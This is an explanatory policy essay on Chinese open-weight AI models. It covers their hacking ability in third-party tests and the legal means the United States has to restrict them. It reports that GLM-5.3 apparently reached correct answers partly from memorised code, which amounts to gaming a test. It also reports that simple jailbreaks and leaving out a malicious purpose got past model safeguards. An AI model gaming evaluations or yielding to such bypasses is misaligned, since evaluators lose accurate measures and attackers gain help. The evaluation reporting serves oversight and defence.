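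The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, modelled partly on real incidents. The model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Irregular had seen a similar progression in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, which would put GLM-5.3 roughly eight months behind. The research group Epoch AI, which combines several cyber tests into an index, estimates that open-weight models are six to seven months behind (Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

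| Open model | Tester | What the test covered | Months behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber ability | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 |
| GLM-5.3 | Anthropic | Building exploits | 4 to 5, behind Mythos Preview |
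| GLM-5.3 | Epoch AI | Index of cyber tests | 6 to 7 |

### Why the estimates differ

Some tests are too easy to show a gap between models. On one set of competition mathematics problems, CAISI recorded 98.6 percent for GLM-5.2 and 100 percent for GPT-5.5. On its unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

The gap also varies within cybersecurity. KIberblick reports that, by Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 is slightly better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but worse than both at exploiting them. On that benchmark, a regulator worried about criminals discovering new flaws would see no gap. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense* rightly warns against reading the results as proof that Zhipu has caught up in general.

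Small choices in the test set-up can affect a score even more than the task does. When Japan's institute first ran GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, it scored under 4 percent, far below its predecessor. The logs showed that the model had never submitted any code for grading in 32 of the 41 tasks, so the score made the most dangerous open model available look harmless. The testers changed how their software passed the model's earlier reasoning back to it, and the score rose to 52 percent. Zhipu reported 54 percent and CAISI about 61, but CAISI counted the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers generally allowed one.

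The same institute found that GLM-5.3 outscored Claude Opus 4.8, 52 percent to 33 percent. The comparison may overstate GLM-5.3's lead, because the testers improved the settings for the two Zhipu models but used an existing score for Claude.

A model can also score well because it memorised the answers in training. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that researchers examined, memorised code contributed to the result (Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*), though sometimes it only supported a conclusion the model had already reached. Irregular also saw this in closed models, so memorisation makes scores less reliable for both open and closed models without clearly favouring either. It matters most when scores are used to claim that a model can find unknown flaws,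 which no model can have memorised.

Converting scores into months is also difficult because closed models don't improve at a steady rate. In April 2026, AISI observed some of its largest jumps ever, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An open model released in late August that just matched those two would be about four months behind, but one that scored slightly lower might match only February's models, which would put it six months behind. This could explain part of the difference between Anthropic's result and Epoch's.

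Four to eight months is a sensible range for planning, and the short end is safer for network defenders. AISI thinks its method slightly underestimates open models because its testers made no special effort to get the best out of them. The open models are also cheaper to use. AISI estimated that a full-length run on its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with the Claude models they resembled.

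A column in Lawfare concludes that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on securing their systems. The measurements support the recommendation to secure systems more than the claim that the battle is unwinnable. A few months' delay is useful if defenders use it to fix software, as those with access to Mythos Preview did, but achieves very little otherwise.

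None of these tests measures how much an open model could help someone make a biological weapon. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber results.

### What the models refuse to do

Anyone who has an open model's weights can remove its safeguards at low cost, so tests of the unaltered model show only the minimum help an attacker could expect from it.

| Model | Tester | Request | Result |
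|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 30 openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 10 exploit-building tasks | Refused none |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than American models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI | Short hacking tasks | Refused occasionally |
| Kimi K3 | CAISI and AISI | Exploit-building and network attacks | Safeguards did not stop it |
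| GLM-5.3 | Irregular | 13 attack scenarios | Refused none |

A difference in wording may explain GLM-5.2's seemingly contradictory results on the two sets of hacking requests. The 30 questions stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The exploit-building tasks stated no such purpose, and a security engineer might set the same tasks at work. CAISI infers that the safeguards respond more to openly harmful wording than to the work itself. If so, a criminal could avoid triggering them by leaving out the purpose.

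GLM-5.2 was fairly resistant to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. CAISI tried 30 public jailbreaks on it, and they often made its answers less detailed. GLM-5.3 did worse in Anthropic's tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and wants tests that would burden open models, so its choice of attacks deserves some suspicion, though Irregular's result is consistent with Anthropic's.

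More refusals would also hinder defenders, as Hugging Face's security team found with Claude in July. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3's abilities can help people secure their systems.

### Misuse so far

The autumn attacks on South Korean banks are the most serious known case in which criminals reportedly used an open-weight model, in this case one of DeepSeek's. Hacking tools like the one reported typically supply the attack software and track progress, while the model selects the next step. Public reports do not establish how much of the work the model did, or whether the attackers would have failed with an ordinary automated tool.

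The case counts against publishing weights only if the attackers ran their own copy of the model. If they used DeepSeek's API, the company could have seen their requests and closed the account, so the case would instead support better monitoring by DeepSeek. AISI's tests give some reason to doubt that the model was decisive, since V4 Pro got less far through a simulated network than closed models from 2025. However, skilled attackers or poor defences at the banks could have made up for the model's limits.

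In August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. "Open-source" may describe only the software that directs the model, and that software could also work with a closed model. The attack is therefore weaker evidence about open-weight models than it sounds.

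Japan's institute mentions reports of a clearer case, in which attackers installed an open-weight model on cloud computers they had taken over. No AI company could see their prompts, and the victim presumably paid for the computing. A closed model can't be used this way unless someone steals its weights.

Nathan Lambert, who studies open models, wrote on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, although it had been available for more than a month. Blanco reports that Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks does count against predictions of an immediate wave of them. But OpenAI and Anthropic can find misuse in their own records and publish it, whereas Zhipu has no records of how people use private copies of GLM-5.3. Investigators may also need months to work out which model an attacker used, if they ever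 do.

### Control at the source

Only the Chinese government can order Zhipu, Moonshot or DeepSeek not to publish a model, but its existing rules were written for a different purpose. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and registration before launch for services that could influence public opinion, which in practice include general chatbots.

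A national standard sets out the tests. The company must have at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of a sample of these, and no more than 5 percent of a separate set of questions that it should answer. The 31 risks include undermining state power, discrimination, breaches of privacy and inaccurate answers in specialist services. They mostly concern what a chatbot tells its users, so a model that is very good at building exploits could still pass.

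The measures cover only services for the public in mainland China, so they do not apply to uploading weights to Hugging Face, which China blocks. They are more likely to apply to posting weights on ModelScope, but a downloadable file is not obviously a service. Zhipu runs a chatbot in China, so the authorities probably assess some version of its models. However, the measures do not require developers to wait for that assessment before publishing abroad, or entitle foreign governments to see the results.

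Outside testing usually happens after a model's release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the weights came out and published the one on GLM-5.3 after 20 days. K3 was an exception, because CAISI and AISI tested it before its weights came out, but it was still the developer who decided that the model was safe to publish.

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners could use it in the meantime. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, said that to their knowledge no Chinese laboratory had previously justified such a delay in public on safety grounds.

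Zhipu's explanation for the delay is a little odd. The model's documentation calls its cyber ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected, but Axios reports that the company deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by having it practise. Zhipu may have been surprised by how well the training worked, but it would have expected some improvement.

Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. The screening and monitoring run on Zhipu's servers, so only the training affects copies that other people run. Irregular tested the officially released weights two months later and encountered no refusals. This suggests that the delay did little to make the published model safer, and Zhipu conceded that it could not control what people did with the weights.

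The two-week restriction may have done more for defenders. Zhipu claims that its GLM models have found over 2,400 flaws, more than 1,000 of them high-risk or critical, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers. The company also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. But two weeks is very little time to write a patch and install it on thousands of companies' machines, and Zhipu's restriction ended when it uploaded the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic still require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models.

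Beijing might, for its own reasons, stop Chinese companies from publishing open-weight models. It has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, but no such rule was public by early December 2026. China already requires companies to get a licence to export certain technologies, and in 2020 it added recommendation algorithms like TikTok's to the list while Washington was trying to force the app's sale. Its regulations define a technology export as a transfer through trade, investment or cooperation, which doesn't fit a free upload very well. The authorities could amend the definition, or just tell the companies not to publish.

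A Chinese export limit would work where other countries' rules can't, because it would apply before anyone abroad had a copy of the model. But its likely purpose would be to protect China's technological lead, so officials would hold back the models most valuable to China, which would often but not necessarily be the most dangerous. They might also license access to paying foreign customers, and developers elsewhere could later publish equally capable weights. An export limit would also conflict with the State Council's wish for open-source AI with international influence, since models that foreigners can't download win little influence abroad.

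Officials from the United States and China discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. As far as public reports show, neither government has since promised the other to test models before their weights are released or to delay the release. Even a promise of two weeks' notice, with access for outside testers, would be useful, since the preliminary assessment of K3 took only one week.

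## Could a ban be lawful, and could it be enforced?

The United States can't stop Zhipu from publishing a model, but it could try to stop Americans from using one. Congress has passed no law for that purpose, so officials would have to rely on powers designed for other problems or ask for a new law. Thorlin (2026) argues in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government little room to regulate open-weight AI. Since 2024, for example, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

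### The Entity List

An American company needs a licence to send goods, software or technology to an organisation on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added ten Zhipu companies to the list on 16 January 2025, on the grounds that their AI research advances China's military modernisation (Federal Register, 2025). For these companies, the requirement covers everything subject to the export rules, and officials refuse licence applications by default.

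These restrictions apply to what is sent to Zhipu, so an engineer in Ohio would need a licence to send it a server or unpublished source code, but not to download GLM-5.3. The export rules generally don't cover software that anyone can obtain. A January 2025 rule on exporting AI models, which Commerce no longer enforces, also excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out.

Zhipu predicted that its listing on the US trade blacklist would not substantially affect its business (Zhang, 2025, *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*). It was right about American use of its models. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase runs GLM-5.2 and Kimi in its products and has cut its AI spending nearly in half (Tom's Hardware, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). The listing may still make it harder for Zhipu to get American chips. *How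 Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only at the right chokepoints, and chips are a far better chokepoint than published model files.

A listing would matter more to a company that works closely with the developer. If Commerce listed Moonshot, the listing wouldn't forbid Americans to pay it. But a cloud company that shares K3 revenue with Moonshot may also exchange technical information about running the model, and some of that information could require a licence.

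DeepSeek isn't on the list, even though an interagency committee approved its addition in 2025. Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported in June 2026 that Commerce was holding off on listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing. Commerce had published no additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026 Commerce had still not listed any Chinese open-weight developer over distillation. The delay has probably helped DeepSeek buy American technology, but it has made almost no difference to Americans who run DeepSeek's weights, because a listing would not have barred them from doing so.

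### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions involving foreign property after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat. The Treasury bases many of its sanctions on this law. If it imposed full sanctions on Moonshot, American cloud providers could no longer pay the company without a licence.

But the Act doesn't let the president regulate or prohibit, even indirectly, the import or export of "information or informational materials". Congress added this exemption, known as the Berman Amendment, in 1988 and widened it in 1994. Its examples include films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news feeds, and Congress made clear that the list isn't complete.

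Federal courts have already relied on the exemption to block one ban on Chinese software. President Trump used the emergency law against TikTok in August 2020, but judges blocked the restrictions before they took effect. They found that he had exceeded his powers, partly because banning the service would indirectly restrict the videos that people shared on it.

Whether the exemption covers weights is unsettled. The government could argue that they are a machine component, more like an engine than a film. A company that wanted to keep using them could reply that they are fixed data that anyone can copy and that people use mostly to produce text. The Treasury's sanctions rules generally exempt works that already exist at the time of the transaction, but not works made to order. That distinction favours a published file over an API, through which the developer keeps providing a service. The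 emergency law is therefore a safer basis for blocking payments to Moonshot, or access to its API, than for banning a free download.

### Kaspersky and connected cars

Commerce's rules on information and communications technology and services (ICTS) are the best fit among the existing powers. They let the department prohibit Americans from acquiring, importing, installing or using technology from a company under a foreign adversary's jurisdiction if the risk is unacceptable. *Another Misstep in U.S.-China Tech Security Policy* (Sherman, 2026) says the rules could cover AI models but apply only to future transactions. The definition of a transaction includes managed services and the hosting of apps for download, so Commerce could try to use the rules against both cloud providers and model hubs.

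Before Commerce can ban a transaction, the regulations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 791.100*, require it to explain the risk in writing, give the parties 30 days to respond and seek the agreement of other departments. It then prohibits the transaction, allows it, or allows it on conditions, normally within 180 days of serving its first decision. Among other factors, it may consider whether anyone can reduce the risk in another way. Airbnb could point out that its copies of Qwen run on American servers and send nothing to Alibaba.

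By February 2026 Commerce had used these powers only twice, in quite different ways.

| | Kaspersky order, June 2024 | Connected-vehicle rule, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | One Russian antivirus company | A class of cars and components linked to China or Russia |
| Main concern | Russian law could force Kaspersky to help the intelligence services, and its software has deep access to computers | A foreign government could manipulate cars or collect data from them |
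| What it stops | New sales and updates | Sales of covered cars and software from model year 2027, and hardware imports from model year 2030 |
| Products already in use | People may keep using them at their own risk | People may keep driving older cars |
| Closest equivalent for AI | An order against Moonshot | A rule covering every Chinese model above a certain ability |

Just Security presents both as possible templates. The Kaspersky approach would be quicker, and Commerce could base it on evidence about one developer. But antivirus software soon becomes useless without updates, so cutting them off led people to replace it. A copy of Kimi K3 never needs an update, and an order that let existing users continue, as the Kaspersky order did, would let people keep using copies they had already downloaded.

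A class rule would save Commerce from starting again each time a new Chinese laboratory published a strong model, but it would take longer to issue. The vehicle rule took more than ten months from the first request for comments to the final text, while Zhipu took about two months to replace GLM-5.2 with the much more dangerous GLM-5.3. A rule on models would also be harder to enforce than the vehicle rule, because carmakers are few and easy to inspect, while anyone can upload a derivative of Qwen.

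The vehicle rule also exempts most open-source software, which it defines as software whose complete human-readable source code is available to everyone. Model weights alone don't meet that definition, so Commerce could treat them differently. But it would still have to explain why weights that outsiders can test for years are riskier than car software whose code they can read.

Two legal problems apply to both approaches. The ICTS rules rest on the emergency powers law, so a court could apply that law's exemption for informational materials, the Berman Amendment, to them. John Costello, who oversaw the creation of the ICTS office, has called the amendment "a proxy for the First Amendment" in remarks republished by the think tank CNAS. Commerce must also show that a foreign person has an interest in the property involved. That is easy to show for K3, which earns money for Moonshot, but harder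 for a copy of Qwen that Alibaba has given away permanently. Alibaba could still claim copyright in that copy.

The office would need staff too. Sherman reports that the administration pushed out two of its key officials in January 2026.

### Whether weights are speech

Congress could avoid the exemption by passing a new law, such as Senator Hawley's import ban, but it couldn't avoid the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, so DeepSeek couldn't rely on that protection for what it does in China, though an American hub, host or user could. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda, such as the *Peking Review* that one plaintiff was waiting for.

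The closest software precedents come from the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption programs. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish one he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled in his favour in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government settled, so the ruling has no legal force. Another appeals court reached a similar conclusion in *Junger v. Daley* in 2000.

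*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that these cases don't help publishers of weights. Engineers read source code, but nobody can read billions of weights and learn what their author meant. People distribute weights mainly so that machines can run them. Rozenshtein adds that almost any object can teach people about itself. Selling a padlock isn't speech, for example, even though the padlock is the best way to explain how it works.

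Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, thinks weights are closer to an edited collection of writing, because they preserve a developer's choices about which texts to include and how much each should count. He points out that a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer very differently from one trained on MSNBC transcripts. People can't read weights directly, but they can't read the pits on a compact disc either, and the Constitution protects the music on the disc.

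The comparison with a disc is weak because a disc reproduces a particular song, while a model can produce many different answers, often contradicting one another or its developer's opinions. But Paradis is right that developers can put a viewpoint into a model, and tests of Chinese models on political questions support him. Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on weights could violate users' rights, much as a ban on selling a video game would, even if the game's code isn't speech. He and two co-authors also accept that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*.

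A court might not have to decide whether model weights are speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* in 2001, an appeals court treated a program for unlocking DVDs as speech but still upheld an order against distributing it, because the order concerned what the program did. A court could do the same for a model that builds exploits. It could assume that the weights have some protection, then ask whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict them.

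### What the TikTok decision allows

In *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court followed that approach and unanimously upheld a law that banned TikTok unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, gave up control. The justices assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied. They then asked whether the law served an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary. They found that the law met this test as a way to stop China from collecting data on 170 million American users.

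DeepSeek's own app resembles TikTok in that it sends what users type to a Chinese company, so Congress could ban it with some confidence that the ban would be lawful. The TikTok law also lets the president designate other apps from foreign adversaries, but only if they have more than a million monthly users and let people share and view content. A chatbot that answers each user privately may not qualify.

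The TikTok decision offers much less support for banning a copy of a Chinese model on American servers. That copy sends no data to China, so the reason that persuaded the Court doesn't apply. The law let TikTok continue under new owners if ByteDance no longer had any operational role. A private copy of Qwen has no operational link to Alibaba, so banning it would go well beyond what Congress required of TikTok. The justices also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of their ruling.

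The government would need a different reason, such as insecure code, hidden triggers or help with cyberattacks. Citing Chinese propaganda would be unwise. A law that targets a model for what it says about Taiwan restricts speech because of its message, and courts presume such laws are unconstitutional. The government would have to prove that the ban was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In the TikTok case, Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly distinguished speaking in favour of a foreign adversary from letting it spy on Americans (highlighted in Fitzhenry, 2025). Just Security's proposed standard on "ideological alignment" could therefore weaken an otherwise defensible test.

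### Hosting, commercial use and possession

A ban on selling access to Chinese models is the most likely to survive a court challenge, provided that Congress passes it and bases it on published security tests. It would regulate a paid service, leave researchers free to study the weights, and resemble earlier limits on telecoms equipment. Customers could still use American chatbots, so it would restrict their speech only modestly. If the Commerce Department acted without Congress, a judge might doubt its authority, particularly for a rule covering every Chinese model. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) expects courts to require clear permission from Congress for measures this important to the economy.

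A hub has a stronger constitutional claim than a cloud host because it publishes a file instead of running a service. A rule requiring Hugging Face to get approval before posting weights would look like a prior restraint, meaning a government barrier to publication. Mark and Scher think courts would probably accept an approval scheme with proper safeguards, even if they treated weights as speech. Scher works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI, so this isn't a neutral forecast. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme either way. Those protections would mean quick decisions and prompt access to a judge.

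Banning all commercial use would be harder to defend. It would cover both Airbnb's support summaries and a bank's exploit-building agent, although their risks are very different. A court applying the TikTok test could ask why limits on dangerous uses wouldn't be enough. A ban confined to power stations, hospitals or other sensitive settings would be much easier to defend, because the government could explain the danger in each setting.

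A ban on possession would be the weakest legally. It would make a student liable for a file on her laptop that she had downloaded legally and never shared. In 1969 the Supreme Court held that the state couldn't punish a man for keeping obscene films at home, even though it could punish people for selling them. If weights count as speech, the student could rely on that ruling. Companies would also ask for compensation if they had to delete models they had spent millions of dollars adapting. An article in Lawfare predicts more conflicts between AI rules and the constitutional ban on taking private property without payment, though it's unclear how far that protection extends to intellectual property.

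### Copies, mirrors and hashes

In comments to CNBC excerpted on Slashdot, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan called it "ultimately impossible" to ban Chinese open models because anyone can download the weights. His claim holds for the files, which Tom's Hardware notes are shared through several hubs and through torrents. Torrents let users copy a file directly from one another, so there is no central site to close. A company can also run a model on machines with no internet connection, where a regulator can't see it.

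A ban could still make unaltered copies harder to find. Software can calculate a file's hash, a short code that identifies its exact contents. Hugging Face could compare the hash of every upload with those of banned models and reject matches. But changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, so a compressed or slightly fine-tuned copy would pass. Hashes are more useful to companies that want to obey the law. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) advises companies to record the hash, source, version and licence of every model they use.

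The penalties would worry most businesses. Breaking a rule based on the emergency powers law can bring a civil fine of more than $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. But the government has to discover a violation before it can punish it, and the best-known case of a hidden Chinese model suggests that discovery would often depend on luck.

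### How Kimi turned up inside Cursor

Anysphere launched Composer 2, Cursor's flagship model, in March 2026 without mentioning Moonshot. A developer who posts as Fynn soon found a model identifier that included "kimi-k2p5-rl" in traffic from Cursor. This suggested that Anysphere had further trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Anysphere then acknowledged that Composer 2 was based on the Moonshot model, Broadband Breakfast reported.

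Anysphere said it had used Kimi through an authorised arrangement with Fireworks, and a co-founder admitted the company should have named the model at launch. No rule against using Chinese models applied to Anysphere, so it had little reason to disguise the name. A company trying to evade a ban would have renamed the model, so Fynn would have found nothing.

The case also shows how hard a ban would be to draft. An Anysphere employee said that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the original Kimi model. If so, Anysphere used about three times as much computing on the model as Moonshot did, far more than the one third that would make it the provider under the EU's guidelines. Congress would have to decide whether such a model is still Chinese. If it is, no amount of further training by an American company could make it lawful. If it isn't, companies could get around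 the ban through further training, though this would be expensive.

### What ancestry tests can prove

An investigator who has both sets of weights can often show that two models are related. Developers start training from random numbers, so models trained separately should not match in detail, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses this to build a statistical test. The order of the units in many layers is arbitrary, so the test shuffles it to create equally plausible versions of one model, then checks whether the original matches the other model more closely than the shuffled versions do. If the two models are unrelated, the original has a 1 in 100 chance of matching more closely than all of 99 shuffled versions, and more shuffles can make the evidence stronger.

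The researchers compared all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. A second version of the test also worked when someone had rearranged or partly retrained a model to hide its origin, though without the same exact guarantee about false alarms. This kind of evidence could convince a court, but the investigator needs the suspect model's weights. Anysphere, for example, keeps Composer 2 on servers it controls, so a regulator would need a legal power to demand the weights.

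Investigators who can only send prompts to a model get weaker evidence. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) gave the same prompts to models suspected of being related and measured how often they chose the same next word, compared with unrelated models. Across more than 600 models, the test found 80 to 90 percent of the real derivatives, and 90 to 95 percent of the matches it reported were correct. These results may not carry over to Kimi K2.5, which has about a trillion parameters, because the largest models tested had 4 billion.

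Error rates that look good in research could produce many false accusations in a large search. Suppose a regulator checked 10,000 products, of which 100 contained a banned model, with a test that caught 85 percent of them and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest. The test would flag 85 products that contained the model and 99 that didn't. Such a test can help a regulator decide whom to investigate, but it isn't enough to justify a fine.

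Neither method settles every dispute about origin. A model trained from scratch on Kimi's answers would share none of its weights, so the first test should find no relationship. The second might detect similar answers without showing why they are similar. If a ban also covered distilled models, investigators would need training records or witnesses.

### Who would stop

| User | Likely effect of a ban on hosting and commercial use |
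|---|---|
| Microsoft, Amazon and other large hosts | They would stop selling the models, because their catalogues are public |
| Airbnb, DoorDash and Coinbase | They would replace the models, since staff, auditors and suppliers know about them |
| Start-ups that have adapted Kimi | Most would comply once investors or customers asked, at a high cost to some |
| Companies with an undisclosed Chinese model inside a product they bought | They would carry on until the supplier told them or somebody found it |
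| University researchers | They would probably stop unless the law exempted them |
| Hobbyists with a private copy | Very little would change |
| Criminals | They would keep using their copies or rent servers abroad |
| Companies outside the United States | Nothing would change, except perhaps in products they sell to Americans |

A ban would therefore considerably reduce American companies' dependence on Chinese developers, which is what the House chairmen mainly want. Officials might get much of that effect without a ban. Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, describes a strategy of using procurement rules, threats of Entity List action and public pressure to make companies drop the models themselves. The strategy would avoid many of the constitutional problems, because the companies would officially be making their own choice, but it would leave them no clear rule to challenge in court.

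A ban would do far less to prevent cyberattacks, because at most it could deprive criminals of easy access to the largest models through American hosts.
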